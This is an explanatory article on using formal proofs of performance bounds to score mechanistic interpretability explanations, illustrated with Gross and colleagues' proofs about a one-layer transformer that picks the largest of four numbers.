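# Proof Length and Bound Tightness as a Measure of Interpretability

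## Proving how well a trained network performs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody has written down the procedure they carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that procedure from a trained network's weights, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its compiled file. Researchers usually explain what they find in prose and diagrams, for example that one part of the network finds the relevant word and another part copies it to the output.

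Proof length and bound tightness are two measures of how good an explanation of how a network works is. A researcher first uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's performance on its task. Proof length is the amount of computation needed to check the proof, and bound tightness is how close the bound is to the network's true performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and applied it to a very small network. In their view, a good explanation yields a short proof of a tight bound.

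### Why explanations need a score

Plausible explanations of a network are easy to produce but hard to evaluate. Most existing checks measure faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A researcher deletes or scrambles the parts that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, then tests whether the network still behaves the same way. Causal scrubbing is a well-known method of this kind.

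In the February 2024 seminar slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross pointed out that a test of faithfulness is easy to pass. Suppose somebody offers "I ran the model" as an explanation, together with a full record of the arithmetic on every relevant input. The record is perfectly faithful, but it is far too long to be useful, and most people would not call it an explanation.

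The obvious fix is to require explanations to be short as well as faithful, but then "short" needs a definition. Jason Gross, the first author of the 2024 paper, discussed some possible definitions with Daniel Filan in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP. If length is the number of parts an explanation names, someone can call the whole network a single part. If length is the number of bits needed to describe what the network does, then "it computes the maximum" is a short and true explanation of a network that always finds the largest of several numbers, but it leaves out how the network does it. A proof has to show that these particular weights compute the maximum, and the work of checking that counts towards its length.

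Gross was thinking of automated interpretability. He gave Filan the example of OpenAI's project in which one GPT model labels the neurons of another, and he found it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels. A strong optimiser will find any loophole in a score. A person who receives a proof can check and measure it without trusting the system that wrote it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the initial support. Gross came to it from software verification; during his doctorate he was on the team that verified encryption code used for HTTPS. He told Filan that the aim was at first to obtain proofs about networks, but it "sort of morphed" into grading explanations, because proofs are very hard to get and the lessons that interpretability researchers could already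 use were about grading. The subtitle of the February 2024 slides already presents formal proof size as a metric. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also describes the trade-off between length and tightness as a principled measure of an explanation's quality, and identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to applying it to larger networks.

### The theorem

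Every proof in this line of work has a conclusion of the same form. Let M be the network, t an input and l the correct answer to it. Let D be a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and answers, and let f be a scoring function that compares the network's output with the correct answer. The theorem is then

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, for (l, t) drawn from D.

This means that the network's average score over the stated distribution is at least b, which is called the bound. The bound's tightness is b divided by the true average score, so a perfect bound has a tightness of 1. A bound is vacuous if it is so low that it gives almost no information about the network's performance.

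Gross and colleagues applied this template to a task called Max-of-K, in which the network receives K whole numbers and must output the largest. In their main case, K = 4 and the numbers range from 0 to 63, so the correct output for the input 40, 62, 3, 0 is 62. The scoring function is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the accuracy. The distribution makes all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences equally likely.

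Unlike most earlier mathematical work on networks, the Max-of-K theorems concern one trained network, with fixed weights, over all of its inputs. Much of the work on formal verification proves local robustness, meaning that a small change to a particular input leaves the output the same. Such proofs tend to use only the network's architecture. Work in the PAC-Bayes framework proves statistical guarantees about what a training procedure will tend to produce.

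Filan pointed out to Gross that a high average accuracy is little comfort to somebody worried about a few catastrophic outputs. Gross answered that the proofs sort the inputs into cases and bound each case separately, so one can weight the cases differently afterwards, even putting a great deal of weight on the dangerous ones, and keep the same proof strategy. He conceded that the bound might get much worse. His answer also depends on being able to describe the distribution that matters. This is trivial when the inputs are four numbers between 0 and 63, because the distribution already covers every valid input. According to the paper, replacing accuracy with log-loss, which also reflects the network's confidence, takes only a little extra work.

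### The two parts of a proof

A proof of this kind consists of a program and an argument about the program. The program, the bound computation C, takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument, which the paper labels Q and which one can call the soundness argument, shows that this number is a valid bound whatever weights one feeds in:

for every network M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) ≥ b implies nothing by itself, but C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ].

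A high output from the program is meaningful only because of the second inequality, which holds for any weights, good or bad. To prove a theorem about one trained network M, one runs C on M's weights, and the output is b. The proof consists of the soundness argument and a trace, or step-by-step record, of that run.

The soundness argument takes some mathematical work, but a person only has to do it once for any number of networks. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points and used the same arguments for all of them. They wrote the programs in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and the soundness arguments on paper, though Gross says both could be written in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs mechanically).

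The trace is much longer than the soundness argument, because it has to process the network's weights one operation at a time, and even a list of those weights is much longer than any reasonable soundness argument. The paper therefore treats the trace's length as the length of the whole proof. It estimates that length, without writing the trace out, by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. The count excludes the time a researcher spends finding the proof.

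The soundness arguments have one gap. They assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network and C. A complete proof would also bound the rounding error. Gross and colleagues describe what that would involve and expect existing methods to suffice, but leave it to future work.

Two extreme proofs illustrate the two parts. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs*, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) write its program C as a few lines of Python that go through all possible sequences, count those where the network's top output equals the largest number, and divide by the number of sequences. The soundness argument is trivial because the program's output is the accuracy by definition, and the slides leave it as an exercise. The other half of the proof reads "By computation", which gives 0.9973 for the network in the slides.

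That bound is perfectly tight, and for four numbers it takes about a minute to compute. But each number added to the input multiplies the count of sequences by 64. For twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that the computation would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

At the other extreme, a proof can simply state that accuracy is never below 0%. This proof doesn't use the weights, takes no computation to check and holds for every network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* places the two proofs at opposite corners of a plot of length against bound. Running the network on some of the inputs and counting the rest as failures gives proofs between these corners, but requires no understanding of the network. To score well, an explanation must give a better combination of length and bound than those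 proofs do.

### A network that picks the largest of four numbers

Formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software, so Gross and colleagues chose about the simplest network on which the question makes sense. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with only one layer and one attention head. It lacks the other usual components, such as the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of a language model. Its vocabulary has 64 tokens, one for each number from 0 to 63. Each input is four tokens long, the longest for which the brute-force proof was feasible. The network represents each token internally as a list of 32 numbers (its width) and has 8,320 weights in total.

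Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and took under an hour on a single processor. The 151 networks reached an average accuracy of 0.9992 over all sequences.

The network computes its answer as follows.

1. It looks up a list of 32 numbers for each input token and adds another list that encodes the token's position in the sequence.
2. The attention head compares the last token, called the query token, with each of the four tokens (itself included) and gives each a score. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them into four positive weights that sum to 1.
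3. The head transforms the four lists, averages them with those weights, and adds the result to the list for the query token.
4. A final matrix turns the sum into 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the largest logit is the network's output.

Because the network is so shallow, one can multiply its matrices together and write the logits as a sum with three ingredients, which the literature calls paths or circuits:

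logits = softmax(QK scores) · OV + direct path.

The QK circuit (for "query" and "key"; this Q is unrelated to the one in the soundness argument) determines how much weight the head gives each token. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from an attended token into the logits. The direct path runs from the query token to the logits, skipping the attention head.

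With the network in this form, Gross and colleagues could work out its algorithm from the matrices. The QK scores barely depend on the query token and rise steadily with the size of the token it is compared with. This pattern dominates the matrix. In a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple layers ordered by strength, the first layer has a strength of about 7,800 and the second about 13. The score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step in size, so after the exponential, a token gets about 3.4 times the weight of the token one below it.

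In the OV circuit, attending to any token above roughly 6 or 7 raises that token's own logit above all others, which end up about 22 lower on average. The direct path and the terms that depend on position add only small amounts. So the network attends far more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to. On the input 40, 62, 3, 0 from Gross's slides, the logit for 62 is 32.6, while those for its neighbours 61 and 63 are 16.8 and 0.6.

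Two kinds of input are difficult for this algorithm. The copying fails when all four numbers are very small, but only about 0.01% of sequences are like this, and they rarely appear in training. Near ties are more common. If a sequence contains one 62 and three 61s, and the 62 gets 3.4 times as much weight as each 61, it still gets only about 53% of the total. The right answer then depends on how cleanly the OV circuit separates neighbouring numbers. A proof has to account for this, although an explanation like "it attends to the largest token" leaves it out.

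### Worst-case substitution

The explanation also deliberately omits the position terms and the direct path, though neither is exactly zero. Researchers usually justify such omissions by ablation, which means replacing the omitted part with something uninformative and checking whether performance holds. The replacement can be zeros, the part's average value, or its values on another input drawn at random. When Gross and colleagues set the position terms in the QK circuit to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so by the usual standard those terms contribute nothing to performance.

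This is good evidence but not a proof, because it shows how an altered network behaves, whereas the theorem concerns the real one. In the real network, the leftover terms have their actual values, which may add up to hurt performance on some inputs. To get a proof, Gross and colleagues replace the omitted part with the values that would hurt performance most, a worst-case substitution they call pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the actual values, because those are among the values considered and cannot hurt performance more than the worst ones.

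The direct path gives a simple example of how shortening a proof can loosen its bound. The path's contribution depends on the query token, so an exact check would have to cover every combination of largest token and query token. A shorter proof calculates once, for each wrong answer, the most that any query token could raise its score relative to the right answer, and uses that figure throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that the attention head puts the right answer 15 ahead of a wrong one, and the direct path can close the gap by at most 5. Then the right answer stays ahead whatever the query token is, and one check replaces up to 64. But if the head's lead is only 4, the proof has to count these sequences as errors, even where the actual query token has a smaller effect and the network answers correctly.

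Substitution alone does not shorten a proof enough if it must still be done for every sequence. The proofs therefore sort the inputs into groups and, for each group, replace the network's score with a lower bound that takes less computation. The paper calls this a relaxation. The soundness argument shows that, whatever the weights are, the worst case in a group must be among a few boundary cases. The program C then only has to plug in the actual weights, evaluate those cases and add up the groups that pass.

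The attention head computes a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. One could therefore bound the head's output with very little computation by assuming the worst case, in which all of the attention goes to the most harmful token. This reasoning is valid, but Gross and colleagues note that the resulting bound is 0%, because a head that gives no attention to the largest number cannot copy it. To prove anything better, C has to use the network's weights to establish a minimum for the attention that the largest number receives.

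## The frontier of proof length and bound tightness

Researchers can plot each proof about a network as a point, with the proof's length on the horizontal axis and the tightness of its bound on the vertical axis. Short proofs of tight bounds lie towards the top left, the brute-force proof at the top right, and the 0% proof at the bottom left. One explanation usually gives several points, because researchers can build longer or shorter proofs from the same understanding of the network.

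### Dominance

Write L for a proof's length and T for its tightness. Proof A dominates proof B if

L(A) ≤ L(B) and T(A) ≥ T(B), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto frontier is the set of proofs that no other known proof dominates. Suppose a researcher has five proofs about the same network:

| Proof | Length | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.50 |
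| 3 | 300 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

Proof 2 dominates proof 3 because it is a third as long and has a tighter bound. The other four proofs make up the frontier, where switching from one proof to another improves either length or tightness and worsens the other. The frontier is shaped like a staircase, so with a length limit of 500 the best bound is still only 0.50, because proof 4 is longer than the limit.

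Dominated proofs also occur in practice. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on their Max-of-K networks. One strategy, which approximates the attention scores to avoid multiplying out a large matrix, takes about 2²² operations and proves an average accuracy of 0.675. Another multiplies the matrix out, takes about 2²¹ operations, and proves 0.702. For this small network, approximating the scores gives a longer proof and a looser bound, even though that step scales better with vocabulary size.

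### The no-understanding baseline

Running the network on only some of the inputs gives the bounds that an explanation has to improve on. If the network answers k of n inputs correctly, its accuracy over all N possible inputs is at least k/N, because its score on each remaining input is at least 0. This proof takes about nc operations, where c is the number of operations needed to run the network on one input.

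The search for a proof is free, so a researcher can choose the n inputs from those that the network gets right. Then k = n, and a proof of length L gives the bound

b = L / (cN), until b reaches the true accuracy.

Here cN is the amount of computation the brute-force proof needs, so a tenth of that computation proves a bound of 10% and half of it proves 50%. Once the researcher has checked all the inputs that the network gets right, more computation doesn't improve the bound. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross made this point to Filan, who had supposed that the straight line required a perfectly accurate network.

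Strictly speaking, this means the baseline slightly beats brute force. A network with an accuracy of 0.9992 gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong. A proof that skips them reaches the same bound with 0.08% less computation, not counting the computation needed to list which inputs to run.

The baseline works because accuracy has a minimum. Log-loss has no upper limit, so without some further argument, the loss on a single unchecked input could outweigh low losses on any number of others.

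Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations for the 64⁴ = 2²⁴ possible sequences, or 2²³ operations per sequence. With 2²⁵ operations, brute force can therefore check four sequences, which gives a lower bound on average accuracy of 4/2²⁴, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Their "cubic" proof, named because its operation count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses a little of the network's structure and proves an average accuracy of at least 0.953 with the same number of operations. Brute force would need about four million times as many operations to prove the same bound.

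The estimate of 2²³ operations per sequence is high for a network with only 8,320 weights, and the total is open to dispute. But the comparison would hold even if the estimate were much too high. If each sequence took a thousandth as many operations, the same amount of computation would cover about 4,000 sequences and give a bound of 0.02%.

The baseline gets much worse as the inputs get longer. For networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, the cubic proof takes about 2²⁹ operations and proves a bound of 0.884 on average. By the paper's estimates, the same number of operations would be enough to run the network on two of the 2¹²⁰ possible inputs.

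On an ordinary length axis, the baseline is a diagonal line, and the proofs that use the network's structure are all bunched at the left edge. The cubic proof is about a four-millionth of the way across. Gross and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic axis in their 2024 conference slides, where each step multiplies the length by the same factor. On this axis the baseline becomes a curve that is below 1% at 2⁴⁰ operations, reaches 25% at 2⁴⁵, and makes most of its rise in the last two doublings of length.

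### Turning the frontier into a score

If one explanation of a network has a frontier at least as high as another's at every proof length, and higher at some length, it scores better however one weighs length against tightness. But if the frontiers cross, neither explanation is better overall, so frontiers give only a partial order on explanations.

Ranking every pair requires reducing the frontier to a single number. ARC describes proofs on the frontier as giving tighter bounds for a given length or, equivalently, as being shorter for a given tightness. Fixing the length or the tightness turns the corresponding description into a score. One could also measure how far a proof rises above the baseline, or the area under the whole frontier.

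These scores can conflict. Suppose brute force takes 1,000,000 units for a perfectly accurate network. Explanation X gives a proof of length 1,000 and tightness 0.60, and explanation Y gives one of length 100,000 and tightness 0.95. Suppose also that we can fall back on the baseline when neither proof is adequate.

| Score | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness with a budget of 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | X |
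| Tightness with a budget of 200,000 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Y |
| Length needed for tightness 0.5 | 1,000 | 100,000 | X |
| Length needed for tightness 0.9 | 900,000 | 100,000 | Y |
| Height above the baseline (difference) | 0.599 | 0.85 | Y |
| Height above the baseline (ratio) | 600 | 9.5 | X |
| Area under the frontier, ordinary axis | 0.68 | 0.86 | Y |
| Area under the frontier, logarithmic axis from 1 unit | 0.31 | 0.17 | X |

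Even when X and Y are compared by the area under the frontier, which takes every proof length into account, the result depends on whether the length axis is linear or logarithmic. A linear axis gives nearly all its width to long proofs, while a logarithmic axis gives the step from 10 to 100 as much width as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

Filan suggested to Gross a score that compares the area between the baseline and the frontier, which the explanation has gained, with the area still above the frontier. If the published figures for four numbers are plotted on an ordinary axis, with the whole plot as a square of area 1, about 0.45 lies between the baseline and the frontier and only 0.05 above it. This is a high score, but the cubic proof accounts for almost all of the gain. The shorter proofs, which use much more of what the researchers learned about the network, add less than a millionth.

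Gross, thinking of the published logarithmic plots, first answered that no proof could reach most of the area. He thought that with only enough compute for about one run of the network, the best one could do was run it on one input. He then conceded that the logarithmic axis might have distorted his impression, but still thought a large part of the area was out of reach. He would rather measure a frontier against the best possible proofs than against the network's true accuracy. He hadn't calculated any of these areas.

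Gross himself suggested scoring the depth of an explanation by how fast proof length grows with the size of the problem. Running a network on a whole dataset takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of data points. An excellent explanation would reduce this to the number of weights plus the number of data points, which is about the work needed to read each of them once. This score avoids choosing a budget, but it ignores constant factors, which can determine which proof is shorter for a particular network, as with the attention shortcut above. It also leaves out tightness, which Gross would cover with a separate measure of faithfulness such as causal scrubbing.

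ARC has a method that measures an explanation's complexity and its remaining error in bits and adds them, but ARC designed it for explanations that fall short of proof.

### Why more understanding can go with looser bounds

Across the strategies of Gross and colleagues as a whole, proofs that use more understanding give looser bounds, the opposite of what one would expect. Gross and colleagues measure understanding by a proof's unexplained dimensionality, the count of free numbers that the proof must read off the network because the explanation does not account for them. A lower count means more understanding. The brute-force proof leaves about 2³⁰ numbers unexplained and gives a bound of 0.9992. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ and gives a bound of 0.953. One of the proofs that leave 2¹² gives a bound of 0.316.

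Among proofs of similar length, however, better understanding goes with tighter bounds. Two of the strategies take about 2²¹ operations each. Each has to find the worst case of a sum of two terms without checking every combination. The simpler strategy adds the two terms' separate worst cases, even if no input produces both, and proves a bound of 0.349. The other uses the researchers' finding, from studying the network, that some terms hardly change along one of their axes. It splits such a term into an average and a small remainder, keeps the average matched to the right inputs, and assumes the worst only about the remainder. This raises the bound to 0.702. Both strategies leave about 2¹³ numbers unexplained, so unexplained dimensionality does not distinguish them.

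This pattern is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the pooled data. Here the groups differ in proof length. Researchers use their understanding mainly to shorten proofs, and a shorter proof can account for less of the network's detail. The proofs that use the most understanding therefore tend to use the least computation.

Gross and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing proofs to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding some content. A better image format gives a better picture at any file size. But if people use the best format mostly to make tiny files, its pictures will look worse on average than those in cruder formats. Similarly, unless a network can be compressed without loss, more compression will tend to loosen the bound, however good the explanation is.

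They also suggest that poor bounds may reflect gaps in the researchers' understanding. Both explanations could apply to the same proof. To separate them, one would need to know the tightest bound that any proof of that length could give.

### The best-known frontier and the true one

A plotted frontier contains the best proofs found so far. The true frontier would contain the best of all possible proofs, and nobody knows where it lies for the Max-of-K networks. A point on the plot shows conclusively that a proof of that length and tightness exists, but an empty region is much weaker evidence that no proof could fall there.

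The bounds from the shorter proofs of Gross and colleagues could probably be improved. These proofs rely on a table of gaps, which records how far below the largest number the others must be for the proof to guarantee a correct answer. For the network they examined most closely, this leaves out about 6.9% of sequences. In an appendix they sketch further tables that would recover part of the loss with modest extra computation, but they did not program them. Doing so could raise the bound without changing the trained network or the basic account of how it works.

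The gap table also shows how much a researcher's computing resources can matter. Calculating the table in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, though the authors expect that a much faster method is possible. The proof's length includes only storing and checking the table. A researcher who has the computing power to run a long search may therefore find a better proof than a colleague who understands the network equally well.

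The frontier also depends on how many proof strategies someone tries. A hundred of the 102 strategies come from combining ten ways of bounding the attention error, five ways of handling the direct path and two ways of adding up the parts. Somebody who tried only three of these combinations could easily end up with a worse frontier. A fair comparison of two explanations would put the same effort into both, but that is hard to ensure when people write the proofs by hand.

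Gross told Filan that he thought his team had found the main structure of the Max-of-K networks but not the shortest proofs, perhaps because they were missing some tricks. He also expected the best achievable frontier to be different if one could adjust the network's weights to make proofs easier, or if one accepted probabilistic arguments.

### Comparing explanations and comparing networks

Gross described trying different explanations of a network at the same level of detail to see which works better. The network's true accuracy, baseline and true frontier are the same for each explanation, so if one explanation gives better proofs, the difference must come from the explanation or from the skill of whoever wrote the proofs.

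All of these things can differ between two networks, and dividing the bound by the true accuracy corrects for only one of them. Gross and colleagues used the same proof strategies on all 151 of their networks that take four numbers as input, and the bounds still varied. The standard deviation of the bound was 0.009 for the cubic proof and 0.062 for a shorter proof that approximates the direct path. The explanation and the people writing the proofs were the same throughout, so this variation came from the networks.

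Gross and colleagues traced part of the variation in tightness between networks to how well the explanation fitted each one. Some of the shorter proofs treat the QK circuit as if it had only its strongest layer. The bounds from these proofs tended to be tighter in networks where the circuit's first layer was stronger relative to its second. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio between the two layers' strengths accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The rest must come from other differences between the networks, so a lower score for one network does not by itself show that the explanation describes it less faithfully.

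Comparing tasks is even harder. The cubic proof gives a bound of 0.953 for four numbers and 0.884 for twenty, which suggests that the explanation works less well for twenty. But the proof is about 2²² times shorter than brute force for four numbers and about 2¹¹⁹ times shorter for twenty. Most of that difference arises because the twenty-number task has far more possible inputs, which would make brute force longer even if researchers understood both networks equally well.

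## Proofs for a network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of their 151 Max-of-K networks: brute force, the cubic proof and a hundred "sub-cubic" strategies, whose operation counts grow more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size. The sub-cubic proofs are shorter than the cubic proof, but their bounds are much looser.

All of these proofs check the same inequality. For an input whose largest number is m, and for any wrong answer w, let

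Δ(w) = (logit of w) − (logit of m).

The network answers correctly if Δ(w) is negative for every w. The shorter proofs divide the sequences into groups. For each group, they calculate an upper limit on Δ(w) that holds for every sequence in the group, and they count the group as correct only if this limit is negative for every w. The strategies differ in how they form the groups and how carefully they calculate the limits.

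### Pure sequences

In the input 12, 40, 62, 30, the largest number is 62 and the query token is the last number, 30. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get this input right if it gets two simpler inputs right, in which the first two numbers are the same: 12, 12, 62, 30 and 40, 40, 62, 30.

The simpler inputs, called pure sequences, contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest one, the query token and optionally one other number smaller than the largest. The cubic proof checks the network only on pure sequences and derives its behaviour on all other sequences from the results.

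The inference works because of how softmax forms an average. Before softmax rescales the attention weights to sum to 1, each token i has a positive weight pᵢ. Let hᵢ be how far the wrong answer w would end up ahead of the right one if the head attended only to token i. This is negative for tokens that favour the right answer. The attention head's contribution to Δ(w) is then

(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄).

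The direct path adds an amount s, which depends on the query token and the two answers, and so stays the same when the other places change. The network prefers w, or is undecided, if the total is at least 0. Multiplying through by the positive denominator turns this condition into

p₁(h₁ + s) + p₂(h₂ + s) + p₃(h₃ + s) + p₄(h₄ + s) ≥ 0.

Each token now contributes a term that doesn't depend on the other tokens. Suppose the condition holds for a sequence with two different numbers in its free places, so the network gets it wrong. Replacing the number whose term is smaller with a second copy of the other number can't lower the sum, so the network also gets the resulting pure sequence wrong. Therefore, if the network is right on both pure sequences, it is right on the mixed one.

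Here is an example with made-up figures, in which the direct path contributes nothing:

| Token | Weight p | Lead h of the wrong answer | p × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 10 | −20 | −200 |
| Query token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 40 |

For the sequence containing all four tokens, the products sum to −70 and the weights to 15, so Δ(w) is −4.7. With two copies of A and no B, it is −20/17, or −1.2. With two copies of B and no A, it is −120/13, or −9.2. The value for the mixed sequence lies between the other two, which are both negative, so it must be negative too. Gross and colleagues call this a convexity property of softmax, because the extreme values always occur where the free places all hold the same number.

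In this example, B does more harm than A if the head attends to it, but having A in the sequence is worse because A attracts three times as much attention. A proof that treated attention and harm as independent would not account for this. Giving all of the attention to the most harmful token has this problem and leads to a bound of 0%. A pure sequence is a real input, so the program uses the attention that the network would actually give to each token.

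The argument depends on the logits being a linear function of the attention head's average, which is true here because only matrix multiplication follows the head. A multilayer perceptron between the head and the logits would break the step that gives each token its own term. Within that limit, Gross and colleagues say their convexity theorems apply to other tasks in which a network has to retrieve one element of its input.

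The order of the numbers slightly complicates the proof, because the head attends a little more to some places than to others. The numbers before the query token can come in up to (K − 1)! orders, which is 6 for four numbers and about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for twenty. Gross and colleagues prove that only two orders matter for a pure sequence, and the program checks both. One puts the copies of the largest number in the places that get the most attention, and the other puts them in the places that get the least.

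A token's position also has a small effect on what the head adds to the logits. For this effect, the program does use the crude assumption that all of the attention goes to the most harmful position. The assumption loosens the bound only slightly because the effect is small, which the researchers knew from reverse-engineering the network.

### Counting sequences in the cubic proof

The cubic program turns these facts into a bound as follows.

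1. It multiplies the weight matrices together to make five tables: the effects of tokens and of positions on attention, the effects of tokens and of positions on what the head copies, and the direct path.
2. It goes through every largest number m, every query token q up to m, and every possible count c of smaller numbers among the first three places.
3. For each number t smaller than m, it considers the pure sequences with c copies of t and calculates the upper limit on Δ(w). If the limit is negative for every wrong answer, it adds t to a list of safe numbers.
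4. If the list has n entries, it counts C(3, c) × nᶜ sequences as correct, where C(3, c) is the number of ways to choose c of the first three places.
5. It adds up the counts and divides by 64⁴.

The fourth step relies on convexity. If c copies of any safe number are harmless, then so is any mixture of c safe numbers, and the program can count all the mixtures without checking each one.

It can also undercount. Suppose the largest number is 62, the query token is 30, and the first three places hold one 62 and two smaller numbers. There are 3 × 62² = 11,532 such sequences. If 60 of the 62 smaller numbers are safe, the program counts 3 × 60² = 10,800 sequences as correct and leaves out the other 732, which each contain at least one unsafe number. If 61 is unsafe because two 61s draw too much attention away from the 62, the program also leaves out 61, 5, 62, 30, even though this sequence has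 only one 61 and the network may well get it right. Such undercounting helps explain why the cubic proof's average bound is 0.953 when the true accuracy is 0.9992.

For four numbers, the loops in the second and third steps go through 178,816 cases, about 94 times fewer than there are sequences. That explains only a small part of the roughly four-million-fold reduction in computation compared with brute force. The rest comes from calculating each table once and reusing it, so that a case takes fewer than 200 operations on average. This part is less certain because it depends on the paper's high estimate of how much computation it takes to run the network once.

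For a vocabulary of size v and an input of k tokens, the number of cases grows as v³k. Each case needs a softmax over k numbers, so the proof's length grows as v³k². A brute-force proof's length grows as vᵏ⁺¹kd, where d is the network's width, which makes it exponential in the input length.

The cubic proof uses very little of what the researchers learned about these networks. It needs the division into paths and the fact that positions hardly matter. It would still be valid, with a worse bound, for a network that attended to small numbers and copied nothing.

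### Treating all small numbers alike

A sub-cubic proof can't go through every combination of largest number, query token and third number. It also can't do 64 operations for each pair of numbers, since that takes just as long. Gross and colleagues avoid both by using what they found in the QK circuit.

Attention falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step down in size, so numbers well below the largest get almost none, and their exact values hardly matter. The proof therefore comes with the table of gaps described earlier, which gives a gap g for each largest number, query token and count of smaller numbers. The program treats all numbers at least g below the largest as one group and assumes the worst case for them. It counts a sequence as wrong if any number is smaller than the largest by less than g.

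This removes the loop over the third number. For four-number inputs the program has at most 6,301 cases left, about 28 times fewer than the cubic proof. In each case it checks whether the following upper limit is negative:

Δ(w) ≤ D + P + A·h_max + (1 − A)·h_small.

Here D is the most the direct path could help a wrong answer, and P is the most the position terms could help it. A is the smallest share of attention the largest number could get. The term h_max is the wrong answer's lead when the head attends to the largest number, and this lead is negative if copying works. The term h_small is the greatest lead that any sufficiently small number could give the wrong answer.

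The published figures for one network give an idea of how large the gap has to be. When the head attends to the largest number, the right answer is usually at least 7 ahead of every other. When it attends to some other number, the worst wrong answer typically ends up about 43 ahead. Suppose that the input has one largest number and three others, all exactly g below it:

| Gap g | Attention on the largest number | Limit on Δ(w), leaving out D and P |
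|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | +16.3 |
| 2 | 80% | +3.1 |
| 3 | 93% | −3.6 |
| 4 | 98% | −6.0 |

With these figures, the proof can't rule out a wrong answer when the gap is 1 or 2. When the gap is 3, it can if the direct path and the position terms add less than 3.6, and when the gap is 4, that limit is higher. This agrees with the gaps in the proof for that network, which are mostly between 1 and 5. Small gaps are sometimes enough because the right answer's lead is often larger than 7, and because the largest number may appear more than once.

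The limit is looser than it looks, because A and h_small can come from different numbers. The program computes A from the small number that attracts the most attention, and h_small from the one that does the most harm. In the example with tokens A and B, it would combine token A's weight of 3 with token B's lead of 40. No token has both, so the program is checking inputs that can't exist. In the cubic proof, apart from the treatment of positions, every worst case is an actual sequence.

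### The mean-plus-difference trick

The sub-cubic proofs also bound the network's paths separately. The direct path depends on the query token and the wrong answer, and the copying path depends on the wrong answer and the largest number. Checking every combination of the three would take 64³ steps. The simplest way to avoid this is to find the worst case for each path and add the two.

But the two worst cases may involve different wrong answers. If the direct path adds most to the score for 63 and the attention head adds most to the score for 61, summing the two overstates the advantage of any single wrong answer. Gross and colleagues reduce this error with what they call the mean+diff trick.

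Stated generally, the problem is to find a lower limit for f(x, y) + g(y, z) over all values of x, y and z, while looking at no more than two of the variables at a time. Adding the separate minima gives

min f(x, y) + min g(y, z),

where the two minima may use different values of y. Now let f̄(y) be the average of f(x, y) over all values of x, and rewrite the sum as

f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + [f(x, y) − f̄(y)].

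Nothing has changed so far, since f̄(y) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But each bracket still has only two variables, so one can minimise them separately:

min (f + g) ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)].

The part of f that depends on y is now in the same bracket as g, where both must use the same y. The other bracket contains only f minus its average.

For example, let f = 10y and g = −10y + z, where y and z can each be 0 or 1. The smallest value of f is 0, at y = 0. The smallest value of g is −10, at y = 1 and z = 0. Adding these minimums gives −10, which would require y to be 0 and 1 at once. Since f doesn't depend on x, it equals its average, 10y. The first bracket becomes 10y − 10y + z = z, whose minimum is 0, and the second is always 0. The trick gives 0, which is the true minimum because f + g = z.

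The inequality holds for any f and g, but it can give a worse bound than minimizing f and g separately. Let g be 0 everywhere, and let f be 0 except at x = 1, y = 0, where it is 10, with x and y each 0 or 1. The true minimum and the sum of the separate minima are both 0. The average f̄ is 5 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1, so the smallest value of the first bracket is 0. The smallest value of the second is −5, at x = 0, y = 0, so the trick gives a bound of −5. The trick helps when f varies a lot with y and little with x.

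This is the case for the direct path in the Max-of-K networks. It mainly raises the logits of larger numbers, which makes sense because larger numbers are more often the right answer, and it does so by about the same amount whatever the query token is. In the proof, x is the query token, y the wrong answer and z the largest number. The proof needs an upper limit rather than a lower one, so it uses maxima in place of minima but is otherwise the same. The program averages the direct path over query tokens, adds the average for each wrong answer to the attention head's contribution for that answer, and only then picks the worst. It treats the attention on the largest number in a similar way.

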